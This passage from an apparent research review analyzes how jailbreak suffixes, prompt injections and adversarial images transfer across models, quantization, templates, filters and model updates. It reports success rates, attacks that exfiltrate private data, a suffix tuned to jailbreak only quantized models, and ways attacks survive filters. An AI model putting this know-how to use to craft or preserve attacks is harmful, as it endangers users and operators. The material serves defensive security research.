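| Llama 3 8B | 5.6 | 37.0 | 44.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.7 | 44.4 | 44.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.7 | 23.2 | 23.2 |

The paper highlights the results on Llama 3, although its text attributes them to Llama 3.1. The success rate of the fluent injections fell from 71.6% to 44.4%, or 62% of the original rate, while that of the GCG strings fell from 58.69% to 5.55%, or 9% of the original rate.

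Most of the fluent injections' advantage came from the templates the search started with, which people had written for an online game. These templates already succeeded 37.0% of the time on Llama 3 before optimization. Optimization added 13.6 points on the source model and 7.4 on Llama 3, but nothing on Llama 3.1 or GPT-4o mini. With about 250 injections per model, the 7.4-point gain is less than two standard errors if the samples are independent. A human-written template also accounted for much of the success of Huang and colleagues' attack on GPT-4o.

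*Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with a readable sentence printed on a picture of a document. The user asked an ordinary question about the document, and the attack succeeded only if the model used a tool exactly as the attacker wanted. Injections tuned on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded 47% of the time on that model, 20% on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Injections tuned directly on GPT-5.5 and Gemini succeeded 47% and 85% of the time. The paper divides the transferred injections' success rates by these figures to get retention rates of 43% for GPT-5.5 and 46% for Gemini.

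The retention formula gives a different picture. A generic sentence that nobody had tuned succeeded 4% of the time on Claude, 6% on GPT-5.5 and 32% on Gemini. With these rates as baselines, retention was 33% on GPT-5.5:

$$\frac{20-6}{47-4} \approx 0.33$$

On Gemini it was only 16%, or (39 − 32)/(47 − 4). As with the detection prompt, the optimized wording accounted for less of the final score on the target that scored higher, here because Gemini was generally more likely to follow a sentence in a picture.

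These injections also weakened without a change of model. When Chen and colleagues moved each injection to another document with a different question, the success rate fell by about a third, from 47% to 30% on GPT-5.5 and from 85% to 56% on Gemini.

Readable sentences still did much better than images optimized by gradient on open models. Two of the image attacks never succeeded on any of the six models in the study, and a third attack had a success rate of at most 10%. The comparison is not quite even because the readable injections came from a much stronger source model.

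### Whether readability is the reason

Developers can train a model to resist phrases they already know, which could make readable attacks stop working sooner than strange ones. Li and colleagues suggest that this is why injections collected from research papers and online communities never worked on GPT-4o mini in their main test. However, the same injections succeeded 31.7% of the time on that model in two other tasks. The templates from the online game were also public, yet they succeeded 23.2% of the time in the main test. The model may resist familiar phrases, but that can't fully explain why the collected injections always failed in the main test.

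The stronger challenge to the idea that readability helps comes from unreadable prompts that do transfer. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, took ordinary requests, such as one for ways to aerate soil, and searched for garbled strings with the same effect. They collected a model's answers to the original prompt, $p^*$, and used GCG to find a string, $p$, that made those answers as likely as possible. This brings the two prompts closer by the following measure, which is zero when they produce the same range of answers:

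$$d(p^*\|p) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim P(\cdot|p^*)}\big[\log P(a|p^*) - \log P(a|p)\big]$$

Here $a$ is an answer and $P$ is the probability that the model gives it. In five examples, a clear paraphrase by GPT-4 was about three to ten times as far from the original as the garbled string was. So on the source model, a string that is nearly meaningless to a person can match a request more closely than a good paraphrase does.

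Melamed and colleagues then took 100 strings made on Vicuna 7B and tried them on 13 other models. GPT-4 judged whether each answer fully responded to the original request. The answers did so for 71 strings on Vicuna 7B itself, 62 on GPT-4, 75 on Gemini Pro and 36 on Claude 3 Haiku, the lowest result. The strings kept most of their effect on other model families, far more than jailbreak suffixes made with the same search method did.

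However, these strings are partly meaningful. The search began from GPT-4's readable guess at the request, and many results still contain its key words. The string for the soil request includes "aerate soil", and a capable model could probably guess the rest. The task is also easier than a jailbreak. Every chatbot will already explain how to aerate soil, so the string only has to convey the topic, while a jailbreak suffix has to overcome a refusal that differs from model to model.

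*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) gives further evidence that meaning can survive in garbled text. The researchers rewrote passages as strings that look like noise to a person, then asked models questions about them. The models kept 82.0% of their normal accuracy on one set of questions and 61.6% on a set of mathematics problems. The researchers had selected for transfer from the start by choosing strings that several models could translate back into ordinary language.

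Models may nevertheless process the two kinds of text differently. *Unnatural language processing* (2023) compared human-written and machine-generated prompts and found deep differences at every stage of processing. It suggests that language models have developed a separate pathway for unnatural text. If so, the evil twins suggest that these pathways are similar enough across models for some strings to transfer.

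Model size may also affect garbled and readable prompts differently. Melamed and colleagues found that garbled prompts transferred well from large models to small ones in the Pythia family, but less well from small to large. Lesort and colleagues cite earlier research in which readable prompts showed the opposite pattern. The successful transfers from Qwen3 8B to GPT-4.1 mini and from Jev to DeepSeek fit that pattern, as do the unequal losses between Llama and GPT-5. A larger model can usually follow advice written for a smaller one, but a small model may lack the abilities needed to follow a prompt written for a large one. The AEGIS results fit this too, since its prompt failed mainly on smaller models.

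A readable prompt can also work for reasons unrelated to its meaning. Agrawal and colleagues evolved a prompt to make GPT-5 Mini fail at mathematics. The prompt was in clear English, but its added trivia somehow led the model to end most of its responses with the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of its answer. A person reading the prompt would have no reason to expect this failure and could not tell whether another model would make the same mistake.

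## Quantization, tokenizers and image preprocessing

An operator can change how a model responds without further training. Storing the weights at lower precision, adding fixed text around each request and shrinking incoming images all change the computation that an input was optimized for. Whether the input still works depends partly on how much room for error it had on the source model.

### How rounding can reverse a decision

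Developers usually release a language model's weights as 16-bit numbers. In the simplest form of quantization, an operator divides the weights into groups and rounds each one to the nearest of a few evenly spaced values between the group's smallest and largest weight. With $b$ bits there are $2^b$ such values, so the gap between neighboring values is

$$s = \frac{w_{\max}-w_{\min}}{2^b-1}$$

Eight bits allow 256 values and four bits only 16, which makes the gap 17 times as wide at 4 bits. Rounding moves each weight by at most half a gap. If the model multiplies inputs $x_i$ by these weights and adds up the results, the total changes by at most

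$$\frac{s}{2}\sum_i |x_i|$$

Suppose a model complies with a request when this total is positive and refuses when it is negative. It uses three weights, 0.34, −0.26 and 0.14, from a group that runs from −0.7 to 0.8. At 4 bits the gap is 0.1, and the weights become 0.3, −0.3 and 0.1. Two attack strings produce different inputs to this step:

| String | Inputs | Total at 16 bits | Total at 4 bits |
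|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 3, 1 | 0.04 | −0.20 |
| B | 4, 1, 1 | 1.24 | 1.00 |

Rounding lowers both totals by 0.24. String A had only just succeeded, so it now fails, while string B still works. At 8 bits the total could change by at most 0.018, so both strings would still work. In a real model the rounding errors pass through dozens of layers, where they may cancel or build up, but a wide margin still protects an input.

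Developers of fingerprints don't always want a wide margin, because the strongest strings can also work on unrelated models. LLMPrint, the method in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), deliberately keeps one margin narrow. It picks random pairs of tokens and, for each pair, uses GCG to find a prompt that makes the model slightly prefer one of the two as the first token of its answer. The search also keeps every other token well behind, so that a small change in the weights won't make a third token competitive. Because the test combines many prompts, it can still identify a copy when a few preferences reverse.

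Hu and colleagues tested LLMPrint on 463 further-trained and 230 quantized versions of five models, and reported high detection rates with almost no false alarms. The versions it missed had often lost much of their general ability, which would make them less useful to an operator trying to avoid detection.

### Strings on quantized language models

Tan and colleagues tested jailbreak strings on fine-tuned descendants of eight released models, and also ran one descendant of each model at lower precision. The table shows success rates in percent.

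| Released model | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 69 | 66 | 70 |
| Llama 2 13B | 62 | 62 | 57 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77 | 83 | 77 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 83 | 86 | 79 |
| Qwen 7B | 76 | 76 | 74 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81 | 85 | 80 |
| Gemma 7B | 71 | 72 | 69 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 82 | 80 | 82 |

The averages are 75% at 16 bits, 76% at 8 bits and 74% at 4 bits. No model's rate moved by more than six points, and with 100 requests per model, a rate near 75% has a standard error of about four points. Quantization therefore did little or nothing to stop these strings from working. However, the researchers had selected these strings to carry over to fine-tuned models, so they probably had wider margins than ordinary GCG strings.

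Strings not selected that way lost somewhat more effectiveness. *CTCC* (2025), a paper on fingerprinting, tested the optimized prefixes from ProFLingo, which make a model answer a simple question incorrectly. On Llama 2, they worked 100% of the time at 16 and 8 bits and 90% at 4 bits. On Mistral, they worked 92.3% of the time at 16 and 8 bits and 73.1% at 4 bits. The Mistral percentages are consistent with a set of 26 prompts, five of which stopped working at 4 bits.

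Pruning lowered the same prefixes' success rate far more. Removing a random 10% of Llama 2 cut it from 100% to 32%, and choosing the 10% more selectively cut it to 2%. The choice of compression method can therefore matter more than the decision to compress.

An older study found much larger losses from quantization. In *HarmLevelBench*, Belkhiter, Zizzo and Maffeis (2024) optimized attacks on Vicuna 13B for 56 harmful requests, then tried them on copies of the model they had quantized with two common methods, AWQ and GPTQ. They used GCG as well as AutoDAN and PAIR, which both produce readable prompts. The table gives success rates in percent, as judged by people. The retention figures are calculated from these rates, with the success rate of the request alone as the baseline.

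| Input | Original | AWQ copy | GPTQ copy | Retention, AWQ | Retention, GPTQ | New attack on AWQ copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 33.9 | 44.6 | 39.3 | | | |
| GCG | 92.9 | 42.9 | 48.2 | −3 | 15 | 66.1 |
| AutoDAN | 100 | 71.4 | 67.9 | 41 | 43 | 92.9 |
| PAIR | 94.6 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 35 | 41 | 85.7 |

On the AWQ copy, the old GCG strings worked no better than sending the request alone, while the readable attacks kept about two fifths of their effect. Belkhiter and colleagues concluded that quantization offers some protection against transferred attacks. The protection is limited because all three methods worked better when the researchers ran them directly on the AWQ copy, which also complied with more of the plain requests than the original did.

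The result for GCG also depends on the judge. A GPT model rated 41.1% of answers fully compliant on the original model, 62.5% on the AWQ copy and 32.1% on the GPTQ copy. According to both the human judges and a check for refusal phrases, the strings lost nearly all their effect on both copies.

Narrow margins could explain why ordinary GCG strings failed here while Tan and colleagues' selected strings survived. But ProFLingo's prefixes weren't selected to withstand changes either, and they lost at most about a fifth of their success. The quantization method, the kind of answer the string has to produce and Vicuna itself may all contribute. The 2024 study can't separate these causes because it used only one model and 56 requests.

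Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2024), in *Exploring the Robustness and Transferability of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks*, made adversarial patches on 32-bit image classifiers and tested them at lower precision. These patches are small, conspicuous squares that make a classifier mislabel the whole picture. On small pictures in ten categories, success against one network fell from 87.2% to 83.7% at 8 bits, 77.3% at 4 bits and 74.2% at 2 bits. Success against four other networks fell similarly.

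On larger photographs, success against the network Inception-v3 fell from 89.1% to 60.1% at 8 bits and to 50.7% at 2 bits. The researchers had trained the quantized versions with rounding in place, so they differed from the original by more than rounding. The training can't fully explain the drop, because success against a vision transformer quantized without it also fell by about 30 percentage points at 8 bits.

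Guesmi and colleagues found that the gradients for a patch attack on the 32-bit and 8-bit networks had a cosine similarity of only 0.28. The patches may have worked anyway because they change the picture so strongly that even poorly aligned gradients were enough.

### A suffix for the quantized version

An attacker can also target the compressed model from the start. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) searched for a suffix that would jailbreak the 4-bit version of Qwen3-4B but not the 16-bit version, without changing the released weights. They used a variant of GCG that scored each candidate on both versions, favoring suffixes that made the 4-bit version start by agreeing and the 16-bit version unlikely to do so.

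The researchers optimized one suffix on 24 harmful requests and tested it on 426 others. They scored the answers with a judge model trained for the task and, separately, with a check for refusal phrases. The table gives the percentage of answers that each method classified as compliant.

| Judge | Input | 16-bit | 4-bit | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model | Request alone | 35.9 | 44.1 | 8.2 |
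| Judge model | With suffix | 32.6 | 46.2 | 13.6 |
| Refusal phrases | Request alone | 38.3 | 46.2 | 8.0 |
| Refusal phrases | With suffix | 44.6 | 80.1 | 35.5 |

By the judge model's ratings, the suffix widened the compliance gap between the 4-bit and 16-bit versions by 5.4 points, but 3.3 of those points came from the 16-bit version refusing more often. Compliance at 4 bits rose by only 2.1 points (nine of 426 requests), less than one standard error, which is weak evidence that the suffix jailbreaks the 4-bit version. The gap was 25 points on the 24 requests used in the search, so the suffix had also partly overfitted to them.

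The check for refusal phrases gives a much larger gap because the suffix mainly changed how answers began. In a sample of 64 requests, the suffix raised the number of 4-bit answers opening with "Sure" from 2 to 37, and the number of 16-bit answers opening with a refusal from 14 to 33. Many of the agreeable 4-bit answers contained little harmful content. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that the 16-bit version treats the garbled text as a warning sign, while the 4-bit version follows it as a formatting instruction.

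Quantization had a larger effect than the suffix. Without any attack, the 4-bit version complied with 8.2 percentage points more of the harmful requests, a difference of about 2.5 standard errors if the two samples are treated as independent. In another test, with 300 prompts that invite deception, the deception rate rose from 42.7% to 53.7% at 4 bits. It was only 45.3% with AWQ, so the quantization method matters here too.

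A model that complies more often isn't always more dangerous, because its answers may be incoherent. On the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, 4-bit quantization raised compliance with harmful requests from 56.7% to 77.6%, but it also raised the share of incoherent, repetitive answers from 3% to 42%. Agnihotri and colleagues tested only Qwen3 models, tried the suffix on just one of them and gave no confidence intervals.

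A developer who ran safety tests only at full precision would have found that the suffix made Qwen3-4B slightly safer, and would have missed the extra compliance with plain requests at 4 bits. Replaying old attacks on the quantized model can also underestimate the risk. In the 2024 study, the old GCG strings succeeded 42.9% of the time on the AWQ copy, while a new search reached 66.1%. A developer needs to test the version that users will run, both with plain requests and with attacks optimized on that version.

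A company that downloads a model can check that the weights match the developer's release. This would catch tampering that plants a bias hidden until quantization, but it would not rule out a suffix like this one, which requires no tampering.

### Tokenizers, templates and system prompts

GCG searches over tokens, but an attacker usually sends the result as text, which the target's tokenizer then splits again. One tokenizer might split "sunflower" into "sun" and "flower", while another keeps it whole. A model using the second tokenizer would receive one vector instead of two, and every later token would shift one position earlier. A capable model has learned what the word means under its own tokenizer, so readable text should lose little of its effect. A nonsense string could lose more because it has no such meaning.

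None of these studies changed a model's tokenizer while leaving the rest of the model alone. This would be unusual in practice, because a model has a trained embedding for each token and would need new ones for a new vocabulary. A new tokenizer normally arrives with a new model, so its effect is hard to separate from those of the other changes. A different tokenizer doesn't always disable an optimized string. An unreadable suffix found on Llama 3 succeeded on 22% of requests to GPT-4o, which uses a different tokenizer.

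Tests with missing characters give a rough idea of how fragile the strings are. When *CTCC* deleted 5% of characters at random, the success of ProFLingo's prompts fell from 100% to 26% on Llama 2 and from 92.3% to 19.2% on Mistral. Each deletion can change how the text around it splits into tokens, but it also removes information. A new tokenizer would not remove information, so these losses probably overstate its effect. The paper's own fingerprint still worked 91% of the time on Llama 2. It relies on training the model to react to a contradiction between two of the user's messages, and the meaning of those messages presumably survives a few missing letters.

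Researchers have directly measured the effect of changing the text around a string, which includes the system prompt and the chat template that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Changing either one alters the text next to the string and usually the string's position. *SRAF* tested optimized fingerprints on Llama 2 7B under nine system prompts, including ones for a tax adviser, a hiking guide and a Shakespearean character. The fingerprints worked 78% of the time in their original setting, but only 18% to 48% of the time with a system prompt, averaging 26%. An operator can therefore disable most of these strings by adding a system prompt, without changing the model.

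The paper addresses this by optimizing each string on several chat templates and on a pruned relative of the model at the same time. These strings worked 98% of the time in the original setting and 72% to 96% of the time under the nine system prompts, none of which the search had used. However, the rate of false matches on unrelated models rose from 0.3% to 3.5% on average and reached 8% on one model. *RAFP* (2025), another fingerprinting paper, likewise reports that a single GCG run often produces a brittle string. It optimizes over several system prompts and model variants, and accepts a fingerprint only if repeated searches succeed.

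Optimizing strings with several templates also helped them survive changes to the weights. In SRAF's tests, fingerprints optimized on one model with several templates worked 54% of the time on a version of that model with further preference training, compared with 34% for those optimized with a single template. Part of the gain came from higher success on the source model, which rose from 78% to 90%, but the share that carried over also rose, from 44% to 60%. This supports the idea that an input that depends less on the text around it also depends less on a model's exact weights.

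Stronger strings may be less sensitive to formatting. When Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the same data in two different prompt formats, their selected jailbreak strings succeeded 69% of the time with one format and 73% with the other. Adding a watermark, which makes certain tokens slightly more likely so that others can trace the output, changed the success rate by at most three percentage points on any of the eight models.

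Random sampling can also make an input with a narrow margin fail. If a string gives the desired first token a 60% probability, a model that always picks the most probable token will produce it every time, but the same model will often produce a different one if it samples at random. SRAF's single-model fingerprints became less reliable at high randomness settings, while its jointly optimized ones still worked more than 90% of the time.

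### Resized and compressed images

Preprocessing can change every number in an optimized picture before the model receives it. Suppose an attacker brightens one pixel by 8 units and darkens its neighbor by 8. If the service halves the picture's width by averaging pairs of neighboring pixels, the two changes cancel. If the attacker had brightened both pixels, the average would still be 8 units brighter. Resizing and blurring therefore weaken fine-grained changes more than broad ones. JPEG compression also tends to remove fine detail, because it rounds the numbers for fine detail more coarsely than the numbers for broad areas.

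Han and colleagues created images that make a web agent click an attacker's product, then tested how well the images worked after preprocessing. They applied each type of preprocessing to every product picture on the page and measured the percentage of attacks that succeeded and the percentage of ordinary tasks that the agent completed correctly. They used only ordinary tasks that the agent had completed correctly before preprocessing, so its accuracy starts at 100%.

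| Treatment | Attack success | Accuracy on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9 | 100.0 |
| JPEG compression | 75.2 | 89.3 |
| Blur | 82.5 | 100.0 |
| Moderate random noise | 81.4 | 90.2 |
| Strong random noise | 45.7 | 58.5 |

The attack kept about 82% of its effect after JPEG compression and about 90% after blurring. Only strong noise halved the effect, but the noise also made the agent fail four in ten ordinary tasks. A service that already compresses uploaded pictures will therefore stop some of these attacks, but it can't rely on compression as a defense. An attacker who expects a particular kind of processing can also apply it while optimizing the picture, a known technique for making adversarial pictures more durable.

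Image attacks also succeed more often when each pixel is allowed to change more. On shopping tasks, the attack succeeded 93.8% of the time at the standard limit, 73.2% at half that limit and 98.9% at double. The stronger images would probably also survive compression better, but the researchers did not report compression results at each limit. Success was lowest on home-services sites, at 69% to 80% depending on the model. Han and colleagues suggest that the smaller thumbnails on these sites gave the attack fewer pixels to work with, but users there also asked for qualities such as experience, which a picture may influence less.

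The agent chooses a product by writing its label, such as a letter. When Han and colleagues replaced these labels in the input with random six-character codes at every step, attack success fell from 93.8% to 11.7%. Accuracy on ordinary tasks also fell, from 100% to 15.9%, because the models could no longer name the right product reliably. The researchers suggest that training models to use random codes might restore accuracy, but it is unknown whether the attack would then work again.

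## How long an attack stays useful against a deployed service

Compressing a model or resizing its input images can stop an attack by accident. A company that sells access to a model can also stop one on purpose, often without saying how. It may replace the model with one that happens to respond differently, train the next release on examples of the attack, or keep the same model and add a separate filter program that blocks suspicious requests or answers.

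Suppose an old attack succeeds on the current model in a share $a$ of trials without a filter, and the filter blocks a share $f$ of those successes. The attack then succeeds on the service at a rate of

$$a(1-f)$$

Replacing or patching the model changes $a$, and adding a filter changes $f$. Most laboratory transfer tests measure only $a$, and only on models whose developers had not yet seen the attack. Researchers test a string on existing models before publishing it, so the results show how a change of model affects the attack but not how developers will respond to it.

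### Old inputs on successive GPT versions

An early record of this comes from prompts that people wrote themselves. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that users had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. They took 55 prompts from the 11 largest groups of similar prompts and tested them with 390 forbidden questions on three versions of GPT-3.5 from different dates. The table gives success rates in percent. Retention is calculated from the average rates, with the March version as the source.

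| Version | Question alone | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0 | 68.5 | 99.8 | 100 |
| June 2023 | 41.3 | 67.1 | 99.7 | 94 |
| November 2023 | 41.6 | 10.3 | 47.7 | −114 |

The jailbreaks' success rate barely changed with the June version. On the November version, adding a jailbreak made an answer less likely than asking the question plainly. (The model answered many of the plain questions because they included topics it often allowed, such as legal advice and political campaigning.) When a prompt contained a jailbreak that no longer worked, the November version refused even to add 1 and 1, so something in the service was reacting to the jailbreak's wording rather than the question. Shen and colleagues suspected an undisclosed safeguard. An outsider can't tell whether OpenAI had retrained the model or put a filter in front of it.

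Rewording the prompts partly undid the block. The average success rate rose to between 27% and 39%, depending on the technique. That was still below the rate for the plain question, but the best reworded prompt reached 86%. Three prompts from smaller groups still worked more than 80% of the time without any rewording. A block that relies on familiar wording will miss some less familiar prompts.

Five of the prompts worked more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of these had been online for over 240 days. The time it was online may differ from how long it worked.

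In *Robustness Over Time*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2023) tested fixed inputs that developers had less reason to block. They used sentences from a public collection, most of them altered by automatic methods so that older, smaller language models would misclassify them. They later extended the study to ten versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. When classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 lost 28.6% of its normal accuracy on the altered sentences. The loss was 26.0% in January 2024 and 46.2% in April 2024. GPT-4o's loss stayed between 28.8% and 31.8% through November 2024, about three years after the collection appeared.

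Some of this loss may occur because the altered set is harder. On another task, all seven versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lost the same 19.7% when the prompt included worked examples. That would happen if every version gave the same answer to every question, and the figure would then not measure the attack's effect.

### Gemini 2.0's attacks on Gemini 2.5

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested optimized attacks more directly on the company's own models in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. They optimized injections to make an agent send a user's private data to an attacker. A set of 1,799 prompts containing injections tuned on Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% on Gemini 2.5. The success rate on the newer model was about a fifth of the original, but without a baseline for a plain command, these figures don't show how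 much of the benefit of optimization carried over.

This drop reflects both the change of model and training against injections. While developing Gemini 2.5, Google had generated many thousands of successful injections and trained the model to carry out the user's request instead of following them. The replay used five tools that did not appear in this training, so the model had learned something more general than which commands to ignore. But the comparison does not measure how well the old injections would have worked on Gemini 2.5 without the training.

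### Replays from public competitions

Attacks from two large competitions were replayed on more models. The human participants revised their attacks by trial and error, so most of the attacks were probably not optimized inputs in the strict sense.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest held from March 8 to April 6, 2025, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents built on 22 models to break their rules. The organizers then replayed 4,700 successful attacks on 19 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest. The models broke the rules for 20% to 60% of forbidden behaviors when given one attack per behavior, and the figure approached 100% for most models with ten. Related versions, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, tended to share weaknesses.

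A collection of old attacks can therefore remain useful long after most of its members have stopped working. If each attack succeeds with probability $p$ and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attacks works is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.2$ and $n = 10$, this is 89%. The true chance is usually lower because real outcomes are not independent. An agent that resists one attack in a given situation is more likely to resist the next.

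The later contest, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), was harder because an injection had to trigger a harmful action and, in most scenarios, also keep the agent's final answer from revealing it. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The organizers replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on those models and two others. The attacks worked 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL 235B, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. They worked 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, a successor to Gemini 2.5 Pro that had not been in the contest.

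The two Gemini figures are not quite comparable, because the set included attacks chosen for having worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organizers took at most nine attacks per model from each of 41 scenarios, or 369. Even if all 369 had worked again on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rest would have succeeded about 36% of the time on that model:

$$\frac{0.45\times 2679-369}{2679-369}\approx 0.36$$

Excluding the same attacks could raise Gemini 3 Pro's rate to at most 19%. The newer model was therefore harder to attack with old injections, but the replay can't show whether Google had trained it on similar ones.

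Many attacks also failed when the organizers reran them on the model they had originally worked on, though at least half succeeded again on the Claude and GPT models. These failures affect estimates of how long an attack stays useful. If an injection works in 50% of reruns on its original model and 25% of trials on the successor, it has kept half its success rate. Counting its first success as 100% would make it seem to have kept only a quarter.

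Attacks that had worked on the most resistant model transferred best to other models. The 44 injections in the set that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. An injection found on a resistant model may therefore be more likely to keep working after a service changes its model. However, the sample is small, and participants could reuse a successful idea on other models during the contest, which would make transfer look easier than it is.

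### Defenses outside the model

Dziemian et al. and Shi et al. both tested models without their usual filters. The competition's organizers asked some providers to turn their filters off. Both sets of results therefore measure $a$, and the same attacks might succeed less often on the public services.

The size of the reduction depends on the filter. Shen and colleagues tested three filters on answers from GPT-3.5. The best, OpenAI's own moderation service, reduced the average jailbreak's success rate from 68.5% by 9.1 percentage points, which gives an $f$ of 13%. The other two caught 4% and 3% of successes. Against the most effective prompts, OpenAI's filter caught 43% of successes. All three filters date from 2023 and screened for harmful content in general, not for particular jailbreaks.

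Unreadable strings are easier to filter than readable prompts, because a program can flag text to which a language model assigns very low probability. Shi and colleagues set such a filter to flag 1% of harmless text. Their best attack on Gemini 2.0 still succeeded more than 90% of the time, because it used natural language. They expected the filter to help only against the one search method that produced random-looking tokens. A simple filter could therefore stop a nonsense string from working without making the model itself any less vulnerable.

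A defense that stops existing attacks may be less effective against attacks optimized with that defense in place. The researchers tested eight defenses against three search methods. In 16 of the 24 combinations, attacks optimized with the defense in place did at least as well as attacks optimized without it. One of the more effective defenses was a warning, placed after the untrusted text, not to reveal private information. In a test where the agent could leak data through a calendar event, the warning limited the success rate of new attacks from the strongest search method to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. The warning might also stop an agent from sharing information when the user wants it to.

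### How quickly services change models

Developers now release new models weeks apart. OpenAI's *Changelog* entry for August 7, 2026, still gave GPT-5.6 Sol as its example of a general-purpose model for security work. On September 29, less than eight weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol as a cheaper alternative to GPT-6 Astra, which was already available.

A new release ends an attack only for customers who switch to it. Many pin their software to a dated snapshot, which keeps the same weights until the provider shuts it down. According to the schedule quoted in *Clarification needed*, the GPT-5 snapshot of August 7, 2025 will shut down on December 11, 2026, after 16 months. Make, which sells automation software, told customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that that day would be the last for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, about 13 months after Anthropic released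 them in May 2025. Claude Opus 3, released in March 2024, was retired on January 5, 2026, after about 22 months. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* attributes such retirements to the cost and complexity of keeping old models available.

Less popular models can be shut down sooner. In September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Deprecations* that it would shut down a group of older models with declining use over the next six to twelve months. The recommended replacement can also change during the notice period. In June 2026, OpenAI told users of a small image model to move to GPT Image 2 by December, but it now lists two versions of GPT Image 2.6 as the replacement. A customer who tested the first recommendation early may have to test again.

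A company that pins a model snapshot to keep its own optimized prompt working also stays on a model that known attacks work against. Anthropic labels some models "legacy", meaning they will receive no further updates. An attack on such a model could keep working until the model is retired, unless a filter outside the model stops it. The provider can change that filter without changing the snapshot's name.

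Customers who use a model's general name instead of a specific snapshot can receive a new model overnight. Liu and colleagues ran the same tests every week on GPT-3.5 through its general name, starting on January 22, 2024. Between February 12 and 19, accuracy on unaltered text fell on three of the five tasks and rose on one, with similar changes on altered text. OpenAI had switched the name from the June 2023 snapshot to the January 2024 one on February 16. Results barely changed for GPT-4, whose general name still pointed to the same snapshot.

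Few tests have replayed old attacks on models from late 2026. In one that did, old FOA-Attack pictures still fooled Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash much more often than they fooled the GPT-6 models.

### Open-weight models

Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't retire or patch their copies. The developer can publish a safer version, but each operator decides whether to switch. If an operator keeps the same weights, settings and surrounding text, an attack that worked in 2023 will still work. The operator can try to block it by adding a filter or a system prompt, or by fine-tuning the model, though attacks on the original often work on fine-tuned versions too.

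This difference also affects what researchers can safely publish. Dziemian and colleagues shared attacks on closed models with the companies that made them, which helps those companies write patches. They publicly released only the 95 Qwen attacks that had failed on every closed model. Publishing these posed little danger to the closed services, but anyone still running that version of Qwen remains exposed.

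### The method outlasts the input

An attacker whose old input has stopped working can run the search again. To test how much this helps, Shi and colleagues optimized new injections directly on Gemini 2.5. TAP and Actor-Critic produce readable text, while Beam Search produces random-looking tokens. The table gives success rates in percent for stealing a passport number through the email and calendar tools. Of the two, Google's safety training had included only the email tool.

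| Search method | Tool | New attacks on Gemini 2.0 | New attacks on Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | Email | 99.8 | 53.6 |
| TAP | Calendar | 100 | 94.6 |
| Actor-Critic | Email | 66.2 | 40.8 |
| Actor-Critic | Calendar | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| Beam Search | Email | 74.8 | 4.2 |
| Beam Search | Calendar | 98.6 | 0 |

TAP remained effective, and its best attacks took fewer queries to find on Gemini 2.5 than on Gemini 2.0. Shi and colleagues note that if they had only replayed old injections, they would have overestimated the new model's security. But Beam Search almost stopped working, so an upgrade can defeat an attack method as well as individual inputs. A better search might still find an unreadable string that works on Gemini 2.5.

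The jailbreak tests by Liu and colleagues also measure attack methods, in this case TAP, PAIR and GPTFuzz. All three use a target model's answers to improve their prompts, and GPTFuzz does so by mutating templates that people wrote. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each GPT version refused, so higher numbers mean more resistance.

| Version | Request alone | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP |
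|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 71.3 | 14.4 | 25.0 | 28.7 |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 100 | 56.2 | 36.3 | 38.7 |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | 97.5 | 25.0 | 23.1 | 28.7 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 53.7 | 20.6 | 50.0 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 91.2 | 33.8 | 55.0 | 69.4 |
| GPT-4, January 2024 | 85.0 | 53.7 | 68.1 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4, April 2024 | 69.4 | 13.7 | 63.4 | 71.9 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 53.7 | 21.9 | 10.6 | 21.3 |
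| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 68.1 | 45.6 | 21.9 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 71.9 | 55.0 | 22.5 | 35.0 |

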